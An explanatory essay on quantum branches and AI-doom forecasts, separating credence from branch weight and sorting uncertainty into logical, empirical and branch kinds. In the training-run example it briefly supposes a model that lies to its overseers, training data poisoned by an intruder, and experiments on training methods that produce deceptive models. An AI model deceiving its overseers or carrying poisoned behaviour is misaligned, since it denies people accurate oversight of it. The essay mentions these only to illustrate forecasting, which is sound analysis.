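# Does a 50 percent chance of AI doom mean that half of all quantum branches survive?

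## Quantum branches, degrees of belief and three kinds of uncertainty

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, also called the Everett interpretation, holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of history. Hugh Everett III published it in 1957. Some people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence state a probability that AI will cause doom, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. Even for a forecaster who accepts many worlds, a 50 percent probability of doom does not imply that humanity survives in half of the branches. Two simple bets show why.

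Nobody has calculated the digit of pi in decimal place $10^{100}$. Five of the ten digits are even, and no known pattern favours odd or even, so a sensible bettor would take either side at even odds. The same bettor would take either side at even odds on a quantum coin, a device that measures a single particle and shows heads or tails, if the particle's state gives the two results equal weight. In both bets the right credence, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is one half.

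Across the branches, though, the winnings fall very differently. The digit is the same in all of them, so a bet on "even" wins everywhere or loses everywhere. The coin lands heads in half of the branches, by weight, and tails in the other half, so a bet on heads is certain to win in half of them and lose in the rest. (Whether it would matter which of the two bets humanity's survival hung on is a separate question.)

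### How one history becomes many

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its state, which changes over time according to the Schrödinger equation. The equation is deterministic and allows superpositions, which are combinations of several alternatives, each with a number called its amplitude. Textbooks traditionally add a rule that a measurement makes the superposition collapse at random to a single alternative. Everett dropped this rule and treated the measuring device and the person reading it as ordinary physical systems, subject to the same equation as everything else.

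Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, works through the simplest case. A particle's spin is in a superposition of up and down, with amplitudes $c_+$ and $c_-$. The device starts in a ready state, written $|0\rangle$. It would register plus if the spin were up and minus if the spin were down. Given both at once, the equation yields

$$(c_+|\phi_+\rangle + c_-|\phi_-\rangle)\otimes|0\rangle \;\longrightarrow\; c_+|\phi'_+\rangle\otimes|+\rangle \;+\; c_-|\phi'_-\rangle\otimes|-\rangle .$$

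The right side of the equation has two terms, one in which the device reads plus and one in which it reads minus. A physicist who looks at the device joins the superposition, so one version of her sees plus and another sees minus. Nothing in the equation removes either version.

The parts of a superposition belong to one world as long as they interfere, meaning that their amplitudes reinforce or cancel each other. Decoherence separates them. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, explain it as a physical effect of a system's contact with its surroundings. Photons and air molecules scatter off the device's pointer in ways that depend on its position, so an enormous number of particles very soon carry some trace of that position. Interference between "pointer at plus" and "pointer at minus" then becomes far too weak to matter, and each part of the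 superposition evolves as if the other were absent. These isolated parts are the branches. Decoherence needs no physics beyond the Schrödinger equation and also happens outside laboratories, so on this account branching goes on more or less everywhere and all the time.

"Half of all branches" therefore means nothing until the speaker names a branch point, the moment from which the branches under discussion diverge. The branches descending from this morning are a tiny part of those descending from the year 1900, and humanity could easily do well in most of one set and badly in most of the other.

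### Why weight and not a count

Each branch has a weight, which is its squared amplitude ($|c_+|^2$ for the branch where the device reads plus). The weights of all the branches from a given branch point add up to 1. Physicists use the Born rule to predict experimental results, taking these weights as probabilities.

Counting branches, which would give each of two outcomes a probability of one half, gives the wrong answer whenever the amplitudes are unequal. If plus has weight 0.9 and minus 0.1, and a physicist repeats the measurement ten times, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sequences of results and a branch for each, whatever the amplitudes are. Exactly five pluses turn up in 252 of those branches, about a quarter of the count, but together the 252 have only 0.15 percent of the weight. Nine or ten pluses turn up in just 11 branches, which have 74 percent of the weight. The results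 of real experiments fit the weights. As Saunders explains, Everett saw that the total weight of the branches with misleading statistics shrinks exponentially as the number of repetitions grows. Those branches still exist, and observers in them will conclude from an unlucky run of results that the Born rule is false.

There may also be no definite number of branches to count. Decoherence is approximate, and Blackshaw and Franklin leave open whether it yields a unique division into branches. If a physicist draws the boundaries more finely, one branch can become a thousand, but the total weight stays the same. A question about how much of the future survives AI is therefore best put in terms of survival weight, $w$. This is the share of the weight descending from a stated branch point that belongs to branches where humanity avoids doom.

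### A disputed interpretation

Blackshaw and Franklin report that many worlds is, by a significant margin, the most popular realist interpretation among the physicists surveyed. A realist interpretation treats the quantum state as a description of what exists, not just a device for prediction. Many worlds also has serious critics. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a theory containing only a wavefunction, the mathematical object that represents the quantum state, has no localized things that could make up familiar objects such as tables and cats. Defenders reply that tables and cats are patterns in the wavefunction, and that scientists already identify most of the objects they study by their behaviour.

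Probability is the other disputed issue, and it matters more here. If every outcome happens, it is unclear what is left to be uncertain about. One of Saunders's answers is to imagine an observer who shuts her eyes during the measurement. Afterwards there are two observers with their eyes shut, and neither can tell which of the two she is, even if she knows the entire quantum state. David Deutsch and David Wallace argue instead that a rational person who accepts many worlds must weigh outcomes by their branch weight when making decisions. Steeger and Read, in *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*, describe defenders who want to derive chance from principles of belief but cannot agree on how, and critics who think that all such derivations are circular. Some of Everett's defenders deny that weights are chances at all, and treat them as a measure of how much to care about each branch.

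Any claim about the share of branches in which humanity survives is therefore conditional. The arguments that follow assume that many worlds is true and that branch weight plays the role of objective chance. If there is only one world, there is no share of branches for a forecast to match, but the contrast between the digit and the coin still holds in any one-world theory with objective chances.

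### What a known chance does for belief

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard rule connecting chance with belief in 1980 and called it the Principal Principle. Roughly, anyone who knows that the chance of an event is $x$ should have credence $x$ that the event will happen. Steeger and Read set out a more exact version:

$$c(A \mid C_{ch} \wedge E) = ch(A)$$

Here $c$ is a person's credence, $A$ is the event, $C_{ch}$ is the proposition that $ch$ gives the correct chances, and $E$ is the person's other admissible evidence. Lewis offered no formal test of admissibility, but he ruled out information about the future, such as a reliable tip about how the coin will land. For a quantum coin with equal amplitudes, the principle gives a credence of one half.

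The vertical bar in the formula means "supposing that". The principle fixes a person's credence in heads supposing that heads has a given chance, but it doesn't fix how credible that supposition is. For example, a sealed quantum device might be set to give heads either 90 percent of the branch weight or 10 percent. A bettor with no idea which setting was chosen should have credence one half in heads, because credence averages over the possible weights. Yet neither setting gives heads half of the branch weight. The principle can be used to get a credence from a known weight, but not to infer an unknown weight from a credence. Nobody knows the survival weight for AI, so a forecaster who says 50 percent has not thereby estimated that weight at one half.

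The principle is even less useful for the digit of pi. The digit is the same in every branch, so the chance that it is even is either 0 or 1, and we would have to learn the digit to know which.

Lewis held that past events also have a chance of 0 or 1, even for someone who does not know how they turned out. Steeger and Read describe an objection from the philosopher Guido Bacciagaluppi. A bookie flips a fair coin in a back room and asks a customer how confident he is that it landed heads. Then she asks about the next flip, before making it. The customer should say one half both times, so it seems strange for the two flips to have different chances. Isaac Levi's variant of the principle avoids this oddity by allowing intermediate chances for past events. But Lewis's convention is more useful for questions about branches, because every branch that descends from the moment after the flip contains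 the same result. The customer's credence of one half is reasonable, but it is not the fraction of those branches in which the coin landed heads.

### Logical, empirical and branch uncertainty

A single training run can illustrate the different things a forecaster may be unsure about. Suppose a company is about to train a new AI model from a random seed, a number that determines the model's initial settings and the order of its training data. The company will get the seed from a quantum device. Let the branch point be the moment before the device produces the seed.

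Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that mathematics or computation already settles. For example, once the code, data and random seed are fixed, a definite calculation determines the trained model. Whether that model would lie to its overseers in response to a certain prompt then has the same answer in every branch, even if nobody can find it without doing the whole calculation.

Empirical uncertainty concerns facts about the world that are unknown to us but already settled at the branch point, so here too they are the same in every branch. For example, we may not know whether an intruder slipped harmful documents into the company's training data last month. We couldn't find out by calculation alone, but an inspection might reveal it.

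Branch uncertainty is uncertainty about which future branch one will find oneself in, even if one knows everything settled at the branch point. The engineers are uncertain in this way about which seed the device will produce. Each possible seed comes up in some branch, and they could not find out beforehand, by calculation or inspection, which one they will see.

The kind of uncertainty depends on the branch point. Once the device has produced a seed, an engineer who has not looked at it still doesn't know what it is, but every branch from that moment on contains the same seed, so the uncertainty is now empirical. A forecast of doom usually mixes all three kinds, and readers cannot tell the proportions from the headline number.

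Logical uncertainty is the hardest of the three to reconcile with ordinary ideas about probability. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, contrasts two views of probability. Frequentists define it as the fraction of times that something happens over repeated samples, while Bayesians define it as a degree of belief, or the odds that a person would accept on a bet. A thousand correct calculations of the digit of pi would all give the same result, so the one half has to be a degree of belief. But textbook probability theory assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth, so a reasoner who met that standard would never be unsure about pi. Real reasoners have limited time, and *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) builds a formal theory on that fact. The theory treats the answer to a problem as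 a random variable when the problem is too hard to solve exactly with the computing power available.

### A hypothesis that was false all along

A clear case comes from recent computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. The formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three items with "or", where each item is a variable or its negation. With $n$ variables, there are $2^n$ combinations of true and false to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that no method does fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ time.

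Most specialists believed the hypothesis. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, called it "widely believed" in a note from about 2024, which he made public in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His evidence was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm without finding one; the rest was opinion. Seto, in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, reproduces a table in which the complexity theorist Ryan Williams gave the hypothesis 70 percent and a stronger version of it 25 percent. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow acknowledged that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions like the stronger version, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would disprove them soon. It was reasonable to hold such views without a proof. Barak (2012), in *Truth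 vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, had warned against scepticism that throws away all evidence other than proof.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation found by its AI, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm takes time

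$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent here grows more slowly than $n$, so for any constant $c$ it eventually drops below $cn$, and the hypothesis fails. The stronger version implies the weaker one, so it fails too. OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation found by an internal Claude model, also with a Lean version.

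The hypothesis was refuted in October 2026, but it was already false in 1999, in every branch. Williams's 70 percent was a fair summary of the evidence he had, but it did not imply that the hypothesis held in 70 percent of branches, or in any. The history of the discovery may well differ between branches. In some, people probably found the algorithm years earlier, and in others they are probably still looking.

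## How one credence can hide very different spreads of survival

A forecaster who does not know the survival weight $w$ can still think some values more likely than others. She may be confident that $w$ is close to one half. Or she may think that it is almost certainly close to 0 or close to 1, and have no idea which. Either way she has a probability distribution over $w$, and her credence that humanity will survive is the mean of that distribution:

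$$s = E[w].$$

$E$ is the expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. The equation follows from the Principal Principle by the same averaging we used for the sealed quantum device.

Very different distributions can have the same mean. *Ap distribution* (2024), an essay on an idea of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, compares two coins. A bettor knows that the first coin is fair and that the second always lands the same way up, but she doesn't know which way. Her credence in heads on the next toss is one half for both. One toss of the second coin will move her credence to 0 or 1 permanently, while no number of tosses will change her credence for the first. On a graph, her distribution for the fair coin is one spike at 1/2, and her distribution for the other is two equal spikes at 0 and 1.

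Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, because it comes from randomness in the process itself, and the second kind epistemic, because it comes from ignorance about the process. A forecaster of AI doom can have both branch uncertainty, which is aleatoric, and logical and empirical uncertainty, which are epistemic. Averaging over $w$ erases the difference between the two kinds, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out.

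### How strongly two branches agree

The branch correlation, $r$, measures how far apart the forecaster's possible values of $w$ are. Suppose someone picks two branches at random from the same branch point, each with probability equal to its weight. Let $X_1$ be 1 if humanity survives in the first branch and 0 if not, and define $X_2$ the same way for the second.

If the forecaster knew $w$, the first pick would tell her nothing about the second. Each would be a surviving branch with probability $w$, and both would be with probability $w^2$. Since she doesn't know $w$, her credence that both survive is the average of $w^2$ over her distribution. The covariance of the two outcomes, which measures how far they tend to go together, is therefore

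$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2) = E[w^2] - s^2 = \mathrm{Var}(w),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is the variance, the average squared distance of $w$ from its mean. Each outcome taken alone has variance $s(1-s)$. Dividing the covariance by that gives the correlation:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{s(1-s)}.$$

Lenders use the same formula. *Machine Learning in the default prediction of credit portfolios* (Doria, Luciano and Semeraro, 2022) applies to credit cards a model in which every borrower has the same probability $Q$ of defaulting, and the lender is unsure what $Q$ is. Given $Q$, the borrowers default independently. No borrower's default causes another's, but the defaults are still correlated from the lender's point of view, because each one is evidence that $Q$ is high. Similarly, the branches of the quantum state do not influence each other, but they are correlated because an outcome in one would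 be evidence about conditions they share.

A portfolio of 100 loans, each with a 50 percent chance of default, shows how much this matters. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, gives the variance of the number of defaults among $n$ loans as $np(1-p) + n(n-1)\mathrm{Var}(Q)$, where $Q$ is the default probability the loans share and $p$ is its mean. The lender expects 50 defaults whether she knows that $Q$ is 0.5 or thinks it equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.98. In the first case, the standard deviation is 5, and she will almost certainly see between 35 and 65 defaults. In the second, it is 48, and she will see about 2 defaults or about 98.

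There is another way to read $r$. The forecaster's total uncertainty about survival, measured by variance, splits into two parts:

$$s(1-s) = \mathrm{Var}(w) + E[w(1-w)].$$

The first part comes from not knowing the survival weight. The second would remain even if she knew the weight, because she still could not tell which branch she would end up in. So $r$ is the share of her uncertainty that concerns facts already settled at the branch point, and the remaining $1-r$ is branch uncertainty.

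### Four forecasters who all say 50 percent

Four forecasters could each have $s = 0.5$ but hold different views about $w$. The first thinks survival depends on accidents that go differently in different branches, and is sure that $w$ is exactly 0.5. The second has no idea what $w$ is and spreads her credence evenly from 0 to 1. The third thinks existing conditions almost settle whether we survive, so $w$ is either 0.02 or 0.98, with even odds. The fourth thinks existing conditions settle it completely, so $w$ is either 0 or 1, also with even odds.

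| Belief about $w$ | $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ | $r$ | Chance that two branches have the same outcome | Expected survival weight if our own branch is doomed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 or 0.98 | 0.230 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.039 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third forecaster's position, between the quantum coin and the digit of pi, is common. The post *two probabilities*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone with a credence of one half that there is life on Mars, even though the fraction of possible worlds with life there is very close to 0 or very close to 1.

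The last column of the table answers a natural question. If our own branch turns out to be doomed, how well should we expect its siblings (the other branches from the same branch point) to have done? Assume that our branch is a typical one, as if someone had picked it at random by weight. Doom here is then evidence that $w$ is low. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster should multiply her credence in each value of $w$ by $1-w$, the probability of doom at that value, and rescale so that the total is 1. The new mean is

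$$E[w \mid \text{doom here}] = \frac{E[w(1-w)]}{E[1-w]} = \frac{s(1-s)(1-r)}{1-s} = s(1-r).$$

After learning that our branch is doomed, the third forecaster has 98 percent credence that $w$ is 0.02, because doom is 49 times as likely if $w$ is 0.02 as it is if $w$ is 0.98. Her expected survival weight is then $0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.98$, or about 0.039. Half of that comes from the small fraction of branches that survive if most are doomed, and half comes from the 2 percent chance that nearly all the other branches survive and ours was unlucky.

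If our branch survives instead, the same reasoning gives an expected weight of $s + r(1-s)$, which is 0.5, 0.67, 0.96 and 1 for the four forecasters.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, use an equivalent result to find out what an AI model does not know. They train a model to predict pairs of answers to the same question and let it see one answer while it predicts the other. A student who knows the material gains nothing by peeking at a neighbour's paper. In the same way, a well-calibrated model that already has the right probabilities gains nothing from the first answer. Where the answer does help, the size of the improvement reveals the variance of the true probability around the model's estimate. Applied to doom, their formula reads

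$$\mathrm{Var}(w) = (1-s)\,\bigl[P(\text{doom there} \mid \text{doom here}) - (1-s)\bigr],$$

and rearranging it gives $s(1-r)$ for survival there.

Nobody can observe another branch. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why this matters, using a model that reads X-rays and gives a 50 percent chance that a bone needs a cast. The scans with this prediction might all be ambiguous. Or half might clearly show that a cast is necessary and half clearly show that it isn't, with the model unable to tell which are which. If one doctor judges each scan, both situations produce an even mixture of yes and no. Two independent verdicts per scan would reveal the difference, because doctors often disagree about ambiguous scans and never about clear ones. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot help with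 outcomes that occur only once per case, such as what happens to a patient's health.

Humanity's encounter with advanced AI is an outcome of that sort. A forecaster could have a perfect record, with half of all her 50 percent predictions coming true, and we still couldn't infer her spread over $w$ from it. We have to form opinions about $r$ by reasoning about what survival depends on and whether those things were settled before the branches split.

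### When the mean is not enough

$s$ may be enough for a decision that depends on the outcome in only one branch, but not for one that depends on several outcomes together. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends two films to a viewer and succeeds if the viewer enjoys at least one. There are two equally common types of viewer. One film delights the first type and bores the second, and another does the reverse, so each has a 50 percent chance of pleasing an unknown viewer. Two safer films each have a 62 percent chance. If the system rates the films one at a time, it picks the safer pair, and the viewer has a more than 10 percent chance of enjoying neither. The other pair is almost certain to include a film the viewer likes.

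The four forecasters differ in the same way when the question involves more than one branch. Suppose someone picks ten branches by weight. The first forecaster gives a 0.1 percent chance that all ten are doomed, the second 9 percent, the third 41 percent and the fourth 50 percent.

Even $s$ and $r$ together do not fully describe a distribution. Compare the fourth forecaster with someone who thinks that $w$ is either $10^{-20}$ or $1 - 10^{-20}$. For both of them, $r$ is 1 to many decimal places. But if our branch is doomed, the fourth forecaster expects no survivors anywhere, while the other is certain that there are some. Doria and colleagues, citing earlier work on credit risk, say that once the mean and the correlation are fixed, the exact shape of the distribution matters only for the most extreme one percent of losses. Lenders can often ignore that one percent, but it is harder to ignore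 for anyone interested in very thin surviving branches, for instance because they wonder whether the people there could pay for the doomed ones.

### Why the branch point matters

The spread over $w$ depends on the branch point from which we count. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to $w$ being 0.9 or 0.1, counting from an early date. Then $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is 0.16 and $r$ is 0.64. Counting from a later date, when the first dangerous AI is nearly ready, she gives even odds to $w$ being 0.99 or 0.01, so $r$ is 0.96. Her credence in survival is 0.5 in both cases.

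The two opinions are consistent. Between the two dates, chance events, such as an election result or an important researcher's illness, go differently in different branches. If the early $w$ is 0.9, then at the later date about 91 percent of the weight is in branches where survival is 99 percent likely, and about 9 percent is in branches where it is 1 percent likely, so the average is still 0.9. If the early $w$ is 0.1, the proportions are reversed.

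Branches that split later share more history, so their outcomes are more alike. If our branch is doomed, the expected survival weight is 0.18 among branches that split from it at the early date, but only 0.02 among those that split at the later date.

As long as the forecaster learns nothing new, moving the branch point later can raise $r$ but never lower it, because branch uncertainty about the events in between becomes empirical uncertainty, as it did with the random seed. If the branch point is the moment the outcome is settled, $w$ is 0 or 1 and $r$ is 1. Moving the branch point earlier tends to lower $r$, though not necessarily to zero, because logical facts are the same in every branch, however early they split.

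The condition about learning nothing new matters. Palaisti requires forecasts of loan defaults over different periods to start from the same date and information, since new evidence can push an estimate either way. A forecaster who lives from the early date to the later one will read the news and change $s$ as well.

This has caused confusion in real discussions. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), a LessWrong post about deals with AIs across branches, led to a long exchange with the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the outcome is probably overdetermined. Soares had mentioned branches that split at "the last minute". Matolcsi took this to mean the final sixty seconds and could not see why they mattered, but Soares had meant whatever period Matolcsi considered relevant. Matolcsi replied that if the period was more like five years, the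 world seemed too chaotic for the outcome to be so firmly fixed. Soares was fairly confident that fifty years is long enough for quantum events to change which people are born.

Ben Pace, another commenter, suspected that the discussion had got caught up on a second distinction, between the ratio of the different quantum worlds and a person's uncertainty about that ratio. He observed that people can express either as a probability about the future, but did not think the two had the same implications for behaviour. In the notation used here, the ratio is $w$ and the uncertainty is the distribution over it. The first forecaster's 50 percent describes only the ratio, while the fourth's reflects only uncertainty about it.

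### Credence in a fact that logic already settles

The fourth forecaster has a credence of one half in something that existing conditions already settle. Ordinary probability theory can handle her case if those conditions are physical facts she has not observed, but it has difficulty if they are logical facts, because it requires certainty about mathematical truths.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, trace the trouble with uncertainty about mathematics to the rule that if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ is at least as probable as $A$. In logic, a mathematical truth follows from any statement, including $1+1=2$. So if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of that as she is that $1+1=2$. I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Others, including Ian Hacking in 1967, proposed applying the rule only once the reasoner has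 proved that $A$ implies $B$, but this leaves open what she should believe before she has a proof. Choosing the probabilities more cleverly would not help either, because according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), no distribution that a computer could calculate is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Mathematicians nevertheless seem to cope with uncertain conjectures about as well as with uncertain facts.

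Garrabrant and colleagues replace the rule with a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices, which are her credences, so a price of 50 cents means a credence of one half. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time (a standard measure of reasonable speed) can make unlimited profits from her prices while risking only a limited amount.

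A logical inductor has to withstand only betting strategies that are feasible to compute. This weakens an older test of rationality, which says that a reasoner should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. That test is too hard for anyone with limited time to think, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem than the customer can always construct such a set.

For example, suppose the price of "the $n$th digit of pi is a 7" stayed around 15 cents for large $n$. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who kept selling these shares would gain about 5 cents per share on average, and the total gain would grow without limit. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits.

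Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten more follow. For example, its credences are well calibrated and become logically consistent in the limit. The algorithm is inefficient and cannot choose which questions to spend time on. It also does not become certain of a general law as it is given more instances, and no computable method can do this while keeping some of the other properties. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

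The theory also cannot determine what a forecaster's credence in doom should be. Its guarantees apply in the long run, to endless sequences of questions, but AI doom is a single question without a long series of similar ones to learn from.

### What research can change

If researchers discovered every logical and empirical fact settled at the branch point, a forecaster would know $w$, and $w$ would be her credence in survival. Her present distribution over $w$ is therefore also her forecast of what her credence would become. The first forecaster would stay at 0.5. The second could end up anywhere. The third would move to 0.02 or 0.98, and the fourth to 0 or 1.

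None of the forecasters can predict which way research will move her credence, because the average of the credences she might end up with is 0.5 in every case. *Ap distribution* warns against a common misreading of this law, that people should not expect their beliefs to change. The third and fourth forecasters should expect theirs to change a lot.

The proofs of October 2026 reduced credence in the Exponential Time Hypothesis to zero. Most AI research will change credences less, but a good experiment on whether a training method produces deceptive models can still move the credence that it does much closer to 0 or 1.

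Research does not reduce branch uncertainty in this way. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes someone with an unfamiliar coin. She could learn a lot about its bias from a thousand tosses, but the next toss would be just as random. Likewise, if the third forecaster learned that $w$ was 0.98, she would still not know whether her own future lay in the other 2 percent. Her $r$ would drop to 0, since she could learn nothing more about one branch from another. People can use what they learn to make later branches safer, but if some are still doomed, nobody can find out beforehand who will be in them.

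Engineers draw a similar distinction for a different purpose. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (another word for aleatoric) if not. This is a sensible way to decide which studies to pay for, but it does not always match the distinction between settled facts and branch uncertainty. If nobody can see a way to calculate digit $10^{100}$ of pi, an engineer would call it aleatory, although it is the same in every branch. Some of the facts that decide whether humanity survives AI may be equally hard to discover, so a forecaster who is still at 50 percent after years of research cannot conclude that the branches are evenly divided.

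## The view that a probability of doom is a fraction of worlds

People often state forecasts about AI as fractions of worlds. Someone who says "we survive in 20 percent of worlds" may be using a figure of speech to describe her own uncertainty. Or she may mean that some definite share of the physical branches survives, which she estimates at 20 percent. Both readings are reasonable, but people switch between them without noticing.

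### Worlds as ways things might be

On the first reading, the worlds are epistemic possible worlds. Each is a complete way things might be, for all the speaker knows, and it need not exist anywhere. She divides her credence among these worlds, and her credence in survival is by definition the total she gives to those where humanity survives. The sentence is therefore true whether or not quantum mechanics has branches.

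Logicians used this vocabulary before physicists did. In a LessWrong discussion about where the idiom comes from, one participant traced it to modal logic, the study of possibility and necessity, and to work by C. I. Lewis in 1943, fourteen years before Everett's paper. Another said it has almost nothing to do with many worlds, and explained it with an idea from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Suppose a computer program generated everything we observe, but we don't know which program. We give each possible program a starting probability, which is higher for shorter programs (about a thousand times higher for a program 10 bits shorter), and use Bayes' rule to update on what we see. Each program consistent with our observations is a world we could be in. The participant added that this is only roughly how people think, because they are also uncertain about logic.

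One of these programs might compute an entire branching universe. In that case a single epistemic world contains all the branches, and two different numbers are in play. The program's probability measures how plausible a theory is, and a branch's weight is part of what the theory describes. If program $i$ has probability $P_i$ and gives a survival weight of $w_i$, the forecaster's credence in survival is

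$$s = \sum_i P_i\,w_i ,$$

which is the mean of her distribution over $w$, as before. "Twenty percent of worlds" refers to the sum, and says nothing about any one of the $w_i$.

### What the idiom is good for

Talking about worlds is useful for planning. For example, a funder may be unsure how hard alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) is. She might assign a 30 percent probability to worlds where it is easy and humanity has a 95 percent chance of survival, 30 percent to worlds where it is moderately hard and the chance is 50 percent, and 40 percent to worlds where it is hard and the chance is 5 percent. Her overall probability of survival would then be 45.5 percent.

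She can fund one of three projects. The first would raise survival in the easy worlds from 95 to 97 percent, the second would raise it in the middling worlds from 50 to 60 percent, and the third would raise it in the hard worlds from 5 to 10 percent. She can't choose between them using only her overall survival estimate of 45.5 percent. She has to multiply each gain by her credence in that kind of world, which gives 0.6, 3 and 2 percentage points. She should choose the second project, even though she thinks the hard worlds are the most likely.

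The method doesn't require the worlds to be physically real, or even logically possible. Before OpenAI and Anthropic published their refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, a computer scientist could sensibly have planned for "worlds where the hypothesis is true", even though it was false in every branch.

This view becomes confusing when people ask what the surviving worlds are like. KvmanThinking (2025) asked this on LessWrong in *What are the surviving worlds like?*, which was tagged "AI" and "Many-Worlds Interpretation". One reply described a nuclear war or an engineered plague that set technology back without killing everyone, giving people time to find a better approach. That reply could be about what will probably have happened if we survive, or about what happens in the quantum branches that do survive.

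The answers can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent to alignment being easy, in which case 95 percent of the branch weight survives, and 80 percent to its being hard, in which case 1 percent survives, thanks to lucky disasters and delays. Her credence in survival is $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.01$, or about 20 percent. If she learned that humanity had survived, she would be 96 percent confident that alignment had been easy. But if the difficulty of alignment is a logical fact, it is the same in every branch, so she thinks it 80 percent likely that alignment is hard in every surviving branch and that all of them survived by luck.

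### The true probability as a branch weight

On the second reading, the forecast is about the physical branches. *Making Sense of P(doom)* (2025) defines the objective probability of doom as the measure of the quantum timelines in which doom occurs. This probability is real, but nobody has a practical way to find it out, so a person has to act on her credence, which is her best estimate from the evidence. The essay compares this to cancer, where a patient can't know his objective risk exactly, but a good estimate still helps him make decisions about his health.

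The essay also requires a time limit, such as doom within 100 years. The probability of doom by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later, but it need not approach certainty. For example, if the risk is 10 percent in the first decade and halves in each decade after that, the total levels off at about 19 percent. The essay adds that a longer time limit does not make the branching structure itself more dangerous. Extending the limit from 10 years to 100 only means also counting the branches where doom comes in the 90 years after the first decade.

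This reading has the advantage of giving forecasters something to disagree about, and it explains how a careful forecaster could still be badly wrong. It is also coherent to have a credence about a probability. *[Draft] The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads three times in a row. Someone who began with no preference among the possible biases should now have a credence of 80 percent in heads on the next toss. She can also be 95 percent confident that the coin's true chance of heads is between about 0.40 and 0.99.

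However, the word "estimate" can mislead, because it suggests that the true value is probably close to the figure given. The coin tosser does think the true chance is probably near 80 percent, but a forecaster who gives even odds to $w$ being 0.02 or 0.98 is certain that the true weight is far from her 50 percent. The cancer comparison has the same problem. A doctor may tell a patient that his risk is 10 percent because one in ten people with his history carries a mutation that makes the disease almost inevitable. That figure can sensibly guide his decision about having a test, but the weight of the branches in which he gets cancer is close to 0 or close to 1.

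*Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* makes the more basic objection that people who disagree about AI doom have different accounts of what would cause it, so there is no single number for the evidence to lead them to. People who disagree about the risk from meteors, by contrast, agree about how meteors cause damage, so new observations push them towards the same number. The objection is a good reason to doubt that forecasters will converge on a probability of AI doom. But if many worlds is true, there would be a branch weight even if nobody ever agreed on how to estimate it.

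### Can all uncertainty be about branches?

A defender of the second reading can try to argue that credence and weight match. *Study Sequence 6* (2026), a set of notes on a series of essays defending Bayesian reasoning, offers two arguments for this.

The first argument is about regret. Suppose each toss of a quantum coin lands heads in 90 percent of the branch weight, and a bettor with a credence of one half accepts a hundred even-money bets on tails. In all but a tiny share of the weight, she loses money overall and her future selves wish she had matched her credence to the weight. This is a good argument for following known weights, but it gives no guidance to a bettor who doesn't know the weight. It also depends on a long series of bets, and humanity will not face AI doom repeatedly.

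The second, more ambitious argument treats all empirical uncertainty as uncertainty about which timeline we are on, including uncertainty about things that have already happened. When astronomers haven't yet worked out whether a large asteroid will hit Earth, its course is already settled, so it will hit in nearly all of the branches descending from today or in nearly none of them. But other branches split from ours long ago, and some of them contain people with exactly our evidence and an asteroid in a different place. Across all the branches where people have our evidence, the share in which the asteroid hits could be close to a reasonable credence.

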